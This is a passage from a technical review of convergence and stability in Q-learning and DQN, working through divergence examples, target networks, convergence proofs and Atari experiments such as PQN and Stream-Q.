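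DQN lowers ε only to 0.1, so its behavior policy isn't greedy in the limit with infinite exploration (GLIE). With such a schedule, tabular Sarsa would not converge to Q∗, but tabular Q-learning still would.

### How one shared weight can make values explode

With a function in place of the table, the average update adds up contributions from every state-action pair:

```
average change in w = α Σ d(s, a) [ (TQ)(s, a) − Q(s, a) ] ∇_w Q(s, a)
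```

When updates for different state-action pairs push the same weight in different directions, the frequencies d now determine which pairs prevail. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy devised a two-state example in which these frequencies determine whether learning converges.

Call the states A and B. A single weight w gives both values, w for A and 2w for B. State A leads to B, and every reward is 0. The true values are therefore 0, and w = 0 represents them perfectly. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, one update on A gives:

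```
w ← w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08 w
```

After 100 such updates, w is about 2,200 times as large as it was at the start. Each update raises A's value towards the discounted value of B, but it also raises B's value by twice as much, so the target moves further away whenever γ is above 0.5.

An agent that learned on-policy would also have to update B. It can't arrive in B without something happening next, and every possibility pushes w down:

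| What follows B | Factor for one update on B | Factor for one update on A and one on B |
|---|---|---|
| The episode ends | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| The agent returns to A | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| The agent stays in B | 0.96 | 1.04 |

In the last case, it takes two updates on B to undo one on A, so learning is stable if B makes up more than two-thirds of the updates. An agent that mostly stays in B easily meets this condition, but an off-policy agent might not. Suppose B has a second action whose value depends on a separate weight, and the behaviour policy nearly always takes that action. The agent then keeps updating A towards 2w but rarely observes what follows the action whose estimated value is 2w.

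The step size doesn't cause the divergence. In the original form of the example, each round refits w to the targets for both states at once, with equal weight. If the agent stays in B, both targets are 1.8w. The best fit to them is 3 × 1.8w / 5 = 1.08w, so w still grows by 8% per round.

### Baird's example and the deadly triad

Leemon Baird published a larger example in 1995. The version in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook has seven states and two actions, and all rewards are again 0. The first action always leads to the seventh state, and the second leads to one of the other six at random. The target policy always takes the first action. The behaviour policy takes it with probability 1/7, so it visits all seven states equally often.

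There are eight weights, more than enough to represent the true values:

```
value of state i, for i = 1 to 6:   2 w_i + w_8
value of state 7:                   w_7 + 2 w_8
```

If w_7 is 10 and all the other weights are 1, the first six states each have a value of 3 and the seventh has a value of 12. With γ = 0.99, every state's target is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Each of the first six is 8.88 below its target, and their updates together raise the shared weight w_8 by 53.28α. The seventh state is 0.12 above its target, and its update lowers w_8 by only 0.24α. Raising w_8 raises the seventh state's value and therefore all the targets. Under the target policy, the agent would spend nearly all its time in the seventh state, so the decreases in w_8 would outweigh the increases.

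Both examples combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. Without function approximation, the tabular theorem applies. Without bootstrapping, the targets are observed returns, which don't change when the weights do. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that value estimates for a fixed policy converge when the data is on-policy and the function is linear in its weights. Combining all three makes divergence possible but not certain, as the two-thirds threshold shows.

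### What a target network can and cannot fix

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the bootstrapping part of the triad as a target that changes too rapidly. A target network might therefore help, because it makes the target change slowly. The two-state example is small enough to check whether this works.

If the agent updates only A and copies w to the target network every k updates, the target stays fixed between copies and w moves towards 1.8 times its value at the last copy. Each copy therefore multiplies the target weight by 1.8 − 0.8 × 0.9^k.

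| Updates between copies | Growth of w over 100 updates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200-fold |
| 10 | 66-fold |
| 100 | 1.8-fold |

A slower target network greatly delays divergence, which may be enough for a training run of limited length. But the factor is above 1 for every k, so no copying interval prevents divergence. If the data also include B and the weight is completely refitted between copies, B still has to make up more than two-thirds of the data.

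Convergence proofs for target networks therefore need extra conditions. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 result by Shangtong Zhang, Hengshuai Yao and Shimon Whiteson, who proved convergence for linear functions when the main network learns faster than the target network changes. According to Liu and colleagues, that proof also uses a smooth behaviour policy, keeps the weights within a bounded region and adds regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In the two-state example, a penalty of η times w² changes the growth factor for complete refitting on A from 1.8 to 1.8 / (1 + η), so learning becomes stable once η exceeds 0.8. However, with η at 0.8, the penalty would also reduce an isolated estimate that should be 10 to 5.6.

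Mattie Fellows and colleagues showed in 2023 that a well-chosen copying interval can also guarantee convergence for nonlinear functions and off-policy data. Their result applies to evaluating a fixed policy under regularity conditions. Those conditions must exclude the two-state example with updates only on A, since no copying interval makes that example converge.

Another approach reweights the data instead of changing the target. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 result by van der Laan and Kallus, again for evaluating a fixed policy. Van der Laan and Kallus weight each state-action pair by the ratio of how often the target policy would visit it to how often the behaviour policy does. In the two-state example, this would put nearly all the weight on B, and each refit would multiply w by 0.9. The result doesn't require an exact representation of the true values or the targets, but it does require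 the visiting ratios, which an agent would have to estimate.

### When the policy changes with the estimates

The examples so far keep the behaviour policy fixed, but in DQN it depends on the current weights and can change abruptly. With two actions and ε = 0.1, a tiny update that reverses the order of their estimated values cuts the probability of the previously greedy action from 0.95 to 0.05.

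The training data change just as abruptly. In the workshop example, an agent whose greedy policy is "always run" finds the machine in good condition on about 10% of days. If its value estimates for the worn machine change so that repairing becomes the greedy action, the figure rises to 67%. This change in the data affects only the speed of learning when the values are stored in a table, but with shared weights it also changes the values that learning moves towards.

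Geoffrey Gordon observed in 1996 that Sarsa with function approximation can switch back and forth between policies forever, and Sutton listed the explanation as an open problem in 1999. Standard proofs treat learning as a noisy version of a smooth flow described by a differential equation. With epsilon-greedy, the flow's rate of change jumps when the greedy action changes, and some differential equations with such jumps have no solution. An example is a number that decreases at speed 1 when it is positive and increases at speed 1 otherwise. It should settle at zero, but the equation sets its speed there to 1, so staying at zero doesn't satisfy the equation.

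Gopalan and Thoppe solved this with a differential inclusion, which allows a set of directions at each point. They divide the weight space into regions, each with a single greedy policy. For linear functions, the average update inside a region has a simple form. On a boundary, they allow any weighted average of the updates from the adjoining regions. If one of these averages is zero, the weights can settle on the boundary while the greedy policy keeps switching between the policies on either side.

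The paper's opening example has two states and two actions, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. Two weights determine all four action values, and one setting of them gives Q∗ exactly. The paper reports three runs of a linear version of DQN, with a replay memory and a target network, all from the same starting weights. The greedy policy was already optimal at the start. One run ended with the optimal policy, another settled on a worse one, and the third kept switching between two worse ones.

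The published numbers are enough to work out how an agent gets stuck. For the policy that takes action 2 in both states, we can solve for the weights at which the average update is zero. The calculation assumes that the data match the current epsilon-greedy policy. At those weights the estimates are:

| State and action | Share of data | Estimate | Average target | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
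| State 1, action 1 | 0.8% | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.92 |
| State 1, action 2 | 32.5% | 0.98 | 1.25 | 2.58 |
| State 2, action 1 | 1.7% | −0.56 | 0.50 | 1.91 |
| State 2, action 2 | 65.0% | 0.46 | 0.19 | 1.56 |

Action 2 has the higher estimate in both states, so the agent keeps choosing it, which is a mistake in state 2. When the agent explores action 1 there, the average target is 0.50, well above the estimate of −0.56. In a table, this estimate would rise until it overtook the one for action 2, and the agent would switch. But the four estimates share two weights, so raising this one also changes the other three, and updates on the rest of the data push the weights back. The point is stable, so the weights return to it after a small disturbance. From state 1, this policy has a value of 0.39, compared with 2.58 for the optimal policy.

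Unlike the stuck agent in the first section, which never tried the better action, this agent keeps trying every action. Its values stay bounded and the exact answer is available to it, but it can still end up with a worse policy than it started with. Gopalan and Thoppe also construct a two-state task in which learning converges to the worst policy.

Their main theorem covers linear Q-learning and linear Sarsa with epsilon-greedy exploration, replay and a target network. If the weights stay bounded and the step sizes shrink suitably, the weights approach a set in which solutions of the differential inclusion can stay forever. Such a set may be the optimal weights, a trap like the one in the table or a cycle between policies. The possible sets don't depend on the length of the replay memory or the refresh rate of the target network. However, the steps in the proof become so small that the target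 network eventually keeps up with the main one, so the proof doesn't cover a target network that always lags well behind, like the one in the proof by Zhang, Yao and Whiteson.

### Bounded is weaker than convergent

Liu and colleagues avoid the jumps by making the behaviour policy smooth. With probability ε their agent picks uniformly, and otherwise it uses a softmax, which gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability but never switches abruptly:

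```
μ(a | s) = ε/K + (1 − ε) exp(κ Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(κ Q(s, b))
```

κ controls how strongly the softmax favors the action with the highest estimated value. It equals a constant κ_0 when the length of the weight vector is at most 1, and κ_0 divided by that length when it is greater. Without the division, the policy would switch between actions more abruptly as the weights grew.

Sean Meyn had proved in 2024 that linear Q-learning with this policy eventually stays within a fixed bound. Liu and colleagues added the rate at which the expected squared length of the weight vector falls to a bounded level. They need no target network, replay, regularisation or cap on the weights, but ε must be small enough and κ_0 large enough. The central step is an inequality for the average update h(w):

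```
w · h(w) ≤ −β ‖w‖² + C ‖w‖
```

Here β and C are positive constants. Once the weight vector is longer than C/β, the right-hand side is negative, so the average update pulls the weights back towards zero.

This doesn't contradict the two-state example, where the data stayed the same however large the values became. Here the behaviour policy depends on the values, and when the weights are large, a small ε and a large κ_0 keep that policy close to the greedy one. The agent then mostly collects data about the actions whose values appear in its targets, which lets it correct those values. That correction was missing in the two-state example, where the agent updated only A.

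The theorem doesn't cover epsilon-greedy itself. Liu and colleagues point out that one step of the proof requires the policy to change gradually with the weights, and epsilon-greedy's jumps would invalidate that step. The theorem also doesn't imply that the values are accurate, because the trap in the table above is bounded too. Liu and colleagues cite a result that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard even when Q∗ is exactly linear in the given features, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. A general proof that linear Q-learning quickly finds the best policy is therefore unlikely.

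They also ran the algorithm on what they describe as Baird's example, with ε = 0.1 and κ_0 = 100, and the weights stayed bounded for 1,500 steps. This is weaker evidence than a run on the textbook version would be, because in their description every action leads to the seventh state. In the textbook version, one action leads back to the other six states, which keeps the data off-policy.

### Proofs for neural networks

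The earliest positive results for deep Q-learning treat it as a series of ordinary regression problems. In fitted Q-iteration, each round fixes the targets, trains a network to match them and then computes new targets from the trained network. If training leaves an error of at most e in every value, the contraction property gives:

```
new error ≤ γ × old error + e
```

The error therefore settles at no more than e / (1 − γ), which is 100e for γ = 0.99. Jianqing Fan and colleagues proved a bound of this type for neural networks in 2020. One part of the bound shrinks with each round, and another shrinks as the number of samples grows.

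Their assumptions remove most of what makes DQN difficult. The data are independent samples from a fixed distribution, so the analysis leaves out exploration. The distribution has to cover the states that matter, and the network must be able to represent the targets closely, a condition close to Bellman completeness. The two-state example violates this condition because both targets are 1.8w when the agent stays in B, but the function can only produce pairs of the form w and 2w. In *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object to another assumption in this line of work, that training finds the best possible network in each round, which gradient descent can't guarantee.

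A second group of proofs uses extremely wide networks. During training, the weights of such a network hardly move from their random starting values, so it behaves almost like a linear function. *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning* (2019) used this to prove that the values of a fixed policy converge, and extended the result to soft Q-learning, in which a smooth average replaces the maximum. Liu and colleagues note that Q-learning proofs of this kind need strong conditions on the behaviour policy. One such condition, from a proof for linear functions, is:

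```
γ² E[ max_a Q(s, a)² ] < E[ Q(s, a)² ]     for all weights
```

The left side uses the largest squared value in each state, and the right side uses that of the action taken. With γ = 0.99, the right side must be more than 98% of the average on the left. A fixed policy would have to meet this condition for every setting of the weights, including settings that reverse the order of the actions.

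### The proof for DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration

Zhang and colleagues come closest to the actual algorithm. They analyse a network with several layers, trained by gradient descent on minibatches from a replay memory, with a target network and a decreasing ε. Their theorem concerns the distance between the current weights W_t and weights W∗ that represent Q∗ exactly. Each time the target network is updated, the distance shrinks:

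```
‖W_(t+1) − W∗‖ ≤ [ γ + c (1 − γ) ] ‖W_t − W∗‖,    0 < c ≤ (1 − γ)²
```

The constant c sets the overall level of the ε schedule. A larger c allows the network to start further from W∗ but slows the guaranteed convergence. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the usual practice of exploring a lot at first and less later.

The trade-off in their bound is tiny, though. With γ = 0.99, c can't exceed 0.0001, so the factor lies between 0.99 and 0.990001. When the memory is large, the permitted starting distance also barely changes with c. The theorem gives the direction of ε's effect but hardly explains why the schedule matters in practice.

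Their experiments on the Atari game Pong show a larger effect. They used Double DQN, a variant that chooses the next action with one network and evaluates it with the other. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.01 led to better final scores than fixing it at 0.1 or 0. With ε at 0, the agent improved fastest early but ended with the worst and least stable scores. In a separate test with 400 to 2,500 stored samples, the shortfall from a perfect score was roughly proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, as the theorem predicts.

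The theorem depends on several conditions that ordinary DQN training doesn't meet, or that nobody can check:

| Condition in the theorem | Ordinary DQN |
|---|---|
| Some setting of the weights gives Q∗ exactly | Unknown for Atari |
| The starting weights are close to W∗, within a distance that shrinks as layers get wider | Random starting weights |
| Minibatches are independent samples from the current epsilon-greedy policy | Memory holds data from many past policies |
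| The memory grows with the cube of the layer width | One million transitions |
| ε follows the remaining distance to W∗ | Fixed schedule down to 0.1 |

The second condition matters most because it makes the theorem local. The theorem shows that DQN approaches a good solution once it is near one. How a randomly initialised network would get that near remains unexplained. When a reviewer objected to the condition, Zhang and colleagues fairly replied that it is the state of the art for optimising deep networks.

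The memory requirement is hard to calculate because its bound has unknown constants. For scale, the last hidden layer of the 2015 network is 512 units wide, and 512 cubed is about 134 million. The schedule depends on the distance to W∗, which is unknown to the agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing this distance with a bound, but that bound depends on the initial distance, which is also unknown.

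Even when all the conditions hold, a fixed memory leaves an error. The general bound on it is proportional to:

```
C × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / [ (1 − γ)² √N ]
```

Here C bounds the share of cases in which the greedy action is not optimal. With 18 actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99, a million transitions and the unknown constant set to 1, the error bound is 180C. No return in such a game can exceed 100, so unless C is fairly small, the bound is looser than the limit we already know. Zhang and colleagues can reduce the error to zero only by assuming that C shrinks along with the distance to W∗.

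*Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026) gives guarantees for deep Q-learning from a finite number of dependent samples, where the dependence fades as the samples get further apart in time. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how a network's internal features change during training, which proofs that assume fixed features leave out.

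### Two recent claims that DQN converges

Rawat and Rust write that, thanks to its design features, "DQN is not only convergent" but has also solved large problems. They base the convergence claim on the theorem by Zhang and colleagues. They mention its assumption that the network can represent Q∗, but not that training must start close to the solution and follow a schedule that depends on an unknown distance. The error also falls as 1/√N, where N is the size of the memory, so training for longer with the same memory may not remove it. A more accurate statement would be that a modified DQN converges to within a certain error if it starts close enough to a perfect solution. The Atari successes they cite are evidence of good performance, but an agent can play well while its values are far from Q∗.

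Majhi, Reddy and Mitra (2026) make a stronger claim with much weaker support in *Enhancing NOMA Handover Performance Using Hybrid AI-Driven Modulated Deterministic Sequences*. They train a DQN to reduce interference when mobile users move between base stations, and they assert in a theorem that it converges to the optimal values with probability 1. But their proof sketch uses the update rule for a table and the contraction property of T, with no network weights, so it supports only the 1992 theorem for tabular Q-learning.

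The conditions in Majhi and colleagues' theorem don't fit their system either. The proof assumes finitely many states, while the agent's inputs include speed and signal strength. The theorem requires step sizes to shrink, but the only learning rate given for the simulations is 0.001. It relies on experience replay to provide coverage, although a replay memory contains only actions the behaviour policy has already taken. It also requires ε to decay to zero, but doesn't require the decay to be slow enough for the agent to keep trying every action. In 50 simulated runs, performance levelled off after about 4,200 episodes. Majhi and colleagues conclude that their theory proves convergence within about that many episodes, but the theorem contains no rate of convergence, so the figure can only come from the simulations.

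## Atari experiments on the stability of DQN

The proofs don't show how often an ordinary DQN diverges, so the evidence must come from training runs. On Atari games, DQN's value estimates often become far too large for a while, but they rarely grow without limit. Replay and a target network both help control them. Since 2024, researchers have also trained deep Q-learning agents that replace both with other safeguards.

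### Switching replay and the target network on and off

The researchers behind the 2015 *Nature* paper tested the two components by removing them. They trained agents for 10 million frames on five games, with replay on or off, the target network on or off, and three learning rates. They tested each agent every 250,000 frames and reported the highest average score. Brunskill (2022), in *CNNs and Deep Q Learning*, lists the results:

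| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Removing replay from the full agent lowered the score more than removing the target network did on four of the five games. Without replay, the score fell by 61% on River Raid, 97% on Breakout, and amounts in between on the other three games. Without the target network, it fell by between 17% and 45% on every game except Seaquest, where it fell by 72%, compared with 65% without replay.

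These are peak scores, so they are weak evidence about stability. An agent that learned well and then collapsed would keep the score from its best test. Replay also lets DQN reuse its data, so part of the drop in score without it may come from learning less from each transition. The researchers chose DQN's settings through an informal search on five games, three of which are in the table. They presumably ran this search with both components switched on, which would favour the full agent.

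Brunskill also compares the "neither" column with a linear function of the screen, which scored 62 on Enduro and 2,345 on River Raid, and concludes that a deep network alone sometimes hurts performance. The comparison is uneven because the linear agent had both replay and a target network. With both, the deep network scored 1,006 on Enduro and 7,447 on River Raid.

### Why the maximum tends to be too high

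Q-learning's target uses the highest action-value estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. This error would exist even if Q-learning stored its estimates in a table instead of computing them with a neural network.

Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. The higher estimate is 11 in three of the four cases and 9 in the other, so it averages 10.5. With 18 such actions, the highest estimate is 11 in all but one of the 262,144 cases.

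Bootstrapping then passes the error on to earlier states. If taking the maximum added 0.5 in every state and γ were 0.99, the total bias B would satisfy B = 0.99 × (B + 0.5), which gives 49.5. This case is pessimistic because it assumes that the noise never shrinks. An equal bias in all the values would leave the greedy policy unchanged, but if the bias is larger for some actions than for others, the agent may prefer the wrong action.

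Double DQN, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, chooses the next action with the current weights and values it with the old ones:

```
DQN:         y = r + γ max_a' Q(s', a'; θ⁻)

Double DQN:  y = r + γ Q(s', a∗; θ⁻)
             where a∗ is the action with the highest Q(s', a'; θ)
```

If the two networks in the example had independent errors, the estimated value of the chosen action would be too low as often as too high, and would average 10. When the actions differ in value, the double estimate is slightly too low on average. With true values of 10 and 9.5 and the same errors, the ordinary maximum averages 10.375 and the double estimate averages 9.875.

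Double DQN's two sets of weights come from the same network at different times, so their errors are related and some of the bias remains. Its target can never exceed DQN's, though, because no action has a value above the maximum. In the earlier transition, with a reward of 1 and old values of 2, 3 and 1, both methods give a target of 3.97 if the current network also gives the highest value to the action previously valued at 3. If it now gives the highest value to the action previously valued at 2, Double DQN's target is 2.98.

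### Measuring the deadly triad

A much larger experiment recorded the value estimates themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) trained 336 variants of DQN three times on each of 57 games, for a total of about 57,000 runs of roughly 20 million frames each.

The variants combined four ways of computing the target, returns of 1, 3 or 10 steps, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling from the memory. One sampling method was uniform. The other six used prioritised replay, which favours transitions with large errors:

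```
probability of sampling transition k  ∝  |error of k|^α
```

With α = 1, the agent is four times as likely to sample a transition with an error of 4 as one with an error of 1, and with α = 2, it is sixteen times as likely. Van Hasselt and colleagues tried α values of ½, 1 and 2, each with and without importance weights that partly correct for the uneven sampling.

Rewards were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no return could exceed 100 in absolute value. The researchers tracked the largest absolute action value throughout each run and counted any value above 100 as soft divergence.

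No run diverged without bound, in the sense that none produced a number too large for the computer to represent. Estimates often rose above a million but typically fell back below 100. The two-state example behaves similarly if a second adjustable weight, u, changes its values from w and 2w to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The estimates then explode at first but settle at the correct value of zero.

The choice of target had a large effect:

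| Target | Weights that choose the next action | Weights that value it | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | current | current | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | old | current | 33% |
| Target Q-learning (as in DQN) | old | old | below 33% |
| Double Q-learning (as in Double DQN) | current | old | about 10% |

Inverse double Q-learning reduces overestimation but still takes its values from the network being trained, so the drop from 61% to 33% is a fair measure of how much overestimation contributes. Double Q-learning also reduces overestimation but takes its values from old weights, and the further drop to about 10% shows that a slower-moving target helps too.

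Longer returns had an even clearer effect. Soft divergence occurred in 94% of runs with one-step Q-learning but only 21% with ten-step returns. The ten-step target contains ten observed rewards, which errors in the network can't inflate, and it multiplies the network's value estimate after those rewards by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

Stronger prioritisation made the values less stable. The rate of soft divergence rose from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Leaving out the importance weights raised the rate by up to another ten percentage points.

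The researchers had expected larger networks to behave more like a lookup table and diverge less. With Q-learning, however, the divergence rate rose from 53% for small networks to 67% for larger ones, although the larger networks played better.

Runs with soft divergence generally had lower scores. Some Q-learning agents played reasonably well with values around 1,000, apparently because the errors roughly preserved the order of the actions. The best setting overall combined ten-step returns, a large network, uniform replay and the plain Q-learning target. This setting had no target network, so the long returns apparently made up for the lack of one.

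### What those runs leave open

The 61% figure is an average over all the Q-learning variants, six-sevenths of which used prioritised replay. It is therefore not an estimate of how often a standard DQN becomes unstable, especially since a standard DQN has a target network.

The runs were also short, at 20 million frames. Atari agents usually train for 200 million, so these results can't rule out later divergence, and the settings that looked best may not be the best in longer runs.

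The weakest part of the design is its use of prioritisation to make learning more off-policy. Prioritisation changes how often the agent revisits each stored transition, but not the gap between the greedy policy and the behaviour policy, which used ε = 0.01 in every run. It also selects the transitions with the largest errors, which produce large updates that could be destabilising on their own. The experiment therefore shows that skewed sampling makes soft divergence more common, but it doesn't measure the effect of exploration.

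Similarly, varying the return length doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping, because a longer uncorrected return also depends more on the behaviour policy. This dependence matters less at ε = 0.01 than it would in an agent that explores more.

Finally, the limit of 100 is high. An estimate of 60 for an action worth 5 doesn't count as soft divergence, so moderate overestimation could be much more common than soft divergence.

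### Old data and large memories

Fedus and colleagues varied the age of the replayed data more directly. They measured age by the number of gradient steps since the agent collected a transition. They trained Rainbow on 14 games, with three runs per game, and kept the total number of gradient steps the same throughout. The table gives the median change in score relative to the usual settings, for three of the five memory sizes they tried:

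| Age of the oldest data (gradient steps) | Memory of 100,000 | Memory of 1 million | Memory of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | −31.9% | +16.9% | not run |
| 250,000 | −70.0% | baseline | +18.3% |
| 2.5 million | −78.1% | −56.8% | +28.7% |
| 25 million | −74.9% | −77.4% | −54.6% |

For a given memory size, fresher data generally gave better scores. Fedus and colleagues suggest this may be because the data is more nearly on-policy. But the agents with fresher data also collected more experience. To keep a million transitions no older than 25,000 gradient steps, an agent had to take 40 actions per gradient step instead of the usual four, so it saw ten times as many frames as the baseline over the same number of gradient steps.

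The effect of age looks different when the amount of experience is the same, which requires matching the replay ratio, the number of gradient steps per action. Three cells of the table have the original DQN's ratio of 0.25. Their memories hold 100,000, 1 million and 10 million transitions, and their scores are −31.9%, the baseline and +28.7%, respectively. The agent with the oldest data did best, so the benefit of a larger memory outweighed any harm from stale data.

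Old data can help when rewards are rare. With a replay memory of 10 million transitions, cutting the maximum age of the data from 2.5 million steps to 250,000 improved scores in most games but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents seldom find any reward. Agents that sampled only recent data didn't seem to find the rewards in these two games.

The original DQN did not benefit from a larger replay memory. Increasing its capacity from 1 million to 10 million transitions changed the score by +0.1% at a fixed replay ratio and by −0.4% at a fixed maximum age. Fedus and colleagues added four of Rainbow's components to DQN one at a time, on 20 games. Only n-step returns, with n = 3, allowed DQN to benefit from the larger memory, and removing them from Rainbow eliminated the benefit there.

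One possible explanation is that longer returns weaken the deadly triad. A three-step target multiplies the bootstrapped value by γ³ instead of γ, which might offset the greater mismatch between old data and the current policy. To test this, the researchers gave one-step DQN the same smaller multiplier, but it still gained nothing from a larger memory. This counts against the explanation, although the smaller multiplier also changes the values the agent is trying to learn.

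Fedus and colleagues found more support for an explanation based on noise. Longer returns add up more random rewards, and a large memory gives the agent more varied examples to average over. They normally made the games less predictable with "sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action. When they turned this off, the larger memory helped less, as the noise explanation predicts, but it still helped, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

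Longer returns also affect the score. In *Rainbow* (2017), removing either multi-step returns or prioritised replay caused a large drop in the median score, and the full agent beat both reduced versions on 53 of 57 games. Prioritisation can therefore improve play even though it makes extreme values more common. In the 2018 experiment, poor scores were associated with stronger prioritisation (α = 1 and α = 2).

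### PQN: parallel games in place of a memory

In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Matteo Gallici and colleagues removed the large replay memory and the target network. Their agent, the parallelised Q-network (PQN), plays many copies of a game at once. It follows an epsilon-greedy policy for a few steps in each copy, trains on the combined data and then discards it.

Transitions from different copies come from different moments of play, so a batch contains varied screens, as a DQN batch does, but no data from outdated policies.

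PQN also uses layer normalisation. Within each layer of the network, it subtracts the mean of the units' inputs and divides by their standard deviation, so the signals can't become arbitrarily large. The two-state example shows why this might prevent divergence. Write φ_A and φ_B for the numbers that multiply the shared weight in the two states, which were 1 and 2. An update on A alone changes the weight in proportion to:

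```
(γ φ_B − φ_A) φ_A × w
```

With γ = 0.9, the factor in front of w is 0.8, so w grows. If φ_B were 10, the factor would be 8. If neither feature value can exceed 1 in size, the factor is at most γ²/4, or about 0.2, whatever data the agent collects. A small penalty on large weights is then enough to cancel the growth.

In their proof for networks, Gallici and colleagues split the possible instability into a part due to off-policy data and a part due to the network's nonlinearity. The nonlinear part shrinks as the layers get wider. Normalisation limits the off-policy part to a fixed amount, which a penalty on the final layer's weights can remove. If the network is wide enough, learning then converges without replay or a target network.

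This is a stronger result for off-policy learning than most of the earlier ones, but it assumes a fixed distribution of data, while PQN's data change with its policy. The point of convergence may also be inaccurate, because the theorem guarantees only that the average update there is zero. In practice, PQN converged on Baird's example with normalisation and a small penalty. Normalisation contributed more than the penalty, which the researchers didn't need in any of their other tests.

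### PQN's results and the sense in which it is off-policy

PQN trained on an Atari game in about an hour, while PPO, a widely used on-policy method, took 2.5 hours. PQN also scored higher than PPO on a set of ten games. It outscored Double DQN with the same number of frames, using 780,000 gradient steps instead of 12.5 million. With 100 million extra frames, or another half-hour, it matched Rainbow's median score. Rainbow takes about three days per game, so the researchers report a 50-fold speed-up, which reflects efficient parallel software as well as the change of algorithm.

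After 400 million frames, PQN reached human-level scores on 40 of the 57 games. It did worst on games that are hard to explore, and Gallici and colleagues suspect that epsilon-greedy exploration is too simple for these games.

With a standard replay memory of a million transitions, PQN reached the same final performance as without one but took about six times as long to train. Removing layer normalisation made its scores clearly worse.

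PQN discards old data, which removes the mismatch between the current policy and past ones. It is still off-policy, because its targets use the highest action value in the next state while the agent sometimes acts at random. At the start of training, ε is 1, so the agent learns about a greedy policy from entirely random play.

Its targets also depend partly on what the agent did next:

```
R_t = r_t + γ [ λ R_(t+1) + (1 − λ) max_a Q(s_(t+1), a) ]
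```

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) identifies this as Peng's Q(λ) when describing PQN, its value-based method. On Atari, λ = 0.65 worked best and was much better than the one-step target (λ = 0). In the earlier transition, the reward is 1 and the best next value is 3. If the agent explores and gets a return of only 1 from there, PQN's target is 1 + 0.99 × (0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 3) = 2.68, compared with 3.97 for DQN. PQN therefore learns values between those of the greedy policy and those of the policy it follows.

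### Learning from one transition at a time

PQN still trains on batches and needs many copies of the environment, which a physical robot doesn't have. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) covers a harder case, in which the agent uses each transition once, as it arrives, then discards it.

The researchers reduced DQN's replay memory to one transition and trained it on 58 Atari games for 200 million frames each. Even with the best of 30 settings for each game, its median performance was close to that of random play. Classical Q-learning with a deep network did no better. As the researchers gradually enlarged DQN's replay memory, performance stayed poor at small and moderate sizes and became good only at a large size, although it didn't always improve steadily.

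This is stronger evidence for replay than the 2015 ablation because it covers more games, with longer training and a separate search for good settings. But it still changes several things at once, since a one-transition memory removes the reuse of data, the mixing of different screens and the averaging over a batch.

Their own agent, Stream-Q, replaces these with three kinds of control. It rescales the inputs and rewards using running statistics. Unlike DQN's clipping, this preserves the difference between large and small rewards. It uses layer normalisation and starts with most connections set to zero, so that an update for one screen interferes less with others. It also limits how far any weight can move in one step:

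```
v ← max(β v, |u|)
w ← w + α u / (v + a tiny constant)
```

Here u is the change ordinary Q-learning would make before applying the step size, and β is slightly below 1. If u is usually 0.1 and suddenly jumps to 50, v does too, so the weight still moves by no more than α. The next few updates with u near 0.1 are much smaller than usual, until v decays.

Stream-Q passes rewards back quickly with an eligibility trace, a running sum of recent gradients in which older ones count for less. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8, each correction is about half as large for an action three steps back as for the latest one. The agent resets the trace to zero whenever it takes a non-greedy action, as in Watkins's Q(λ).

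Stream-Q is therefore off-policy in a stricter sense than PQN. It follows an epsilon-greedy policy, uses the maximum action value in its target and doesn't pass later rewards back across an exploratory action. Neither agent learns from data that old policies collected.

Using the same settings for every game, Stream-Q learned where the streaming version of DQN had failed. The safeguards it needed varied by game. On Frostbite, scores fell sharply without layer normalisation, input normalisation, reward scaling or the trace. On Enduro, only removing the limit on updates made much difference.

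Elsayed and colleagues also ran Stream-Q on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, where it learned to play a small version of Pong from the screen. It won about 45% of games in the first 50,000 steps of a 500,000-step run and about 97% in the last 50,000. A replay memory of a million of its 32 by 32 pixel frames would have taken about a gigabyte.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Newer results put Stream-Q ahead of DQN on some games, roughly level on others and well behind on Battle Zone. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) reports scores after 40 million frames, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester. The last column is for QRC, another streaming form of Q-learning, with an extra training task that improves the network's internal features:

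| Game | DQN | Stream-Q | QRC with feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Amidar | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Assault | 0.78 | 1.48 | 3.26 |
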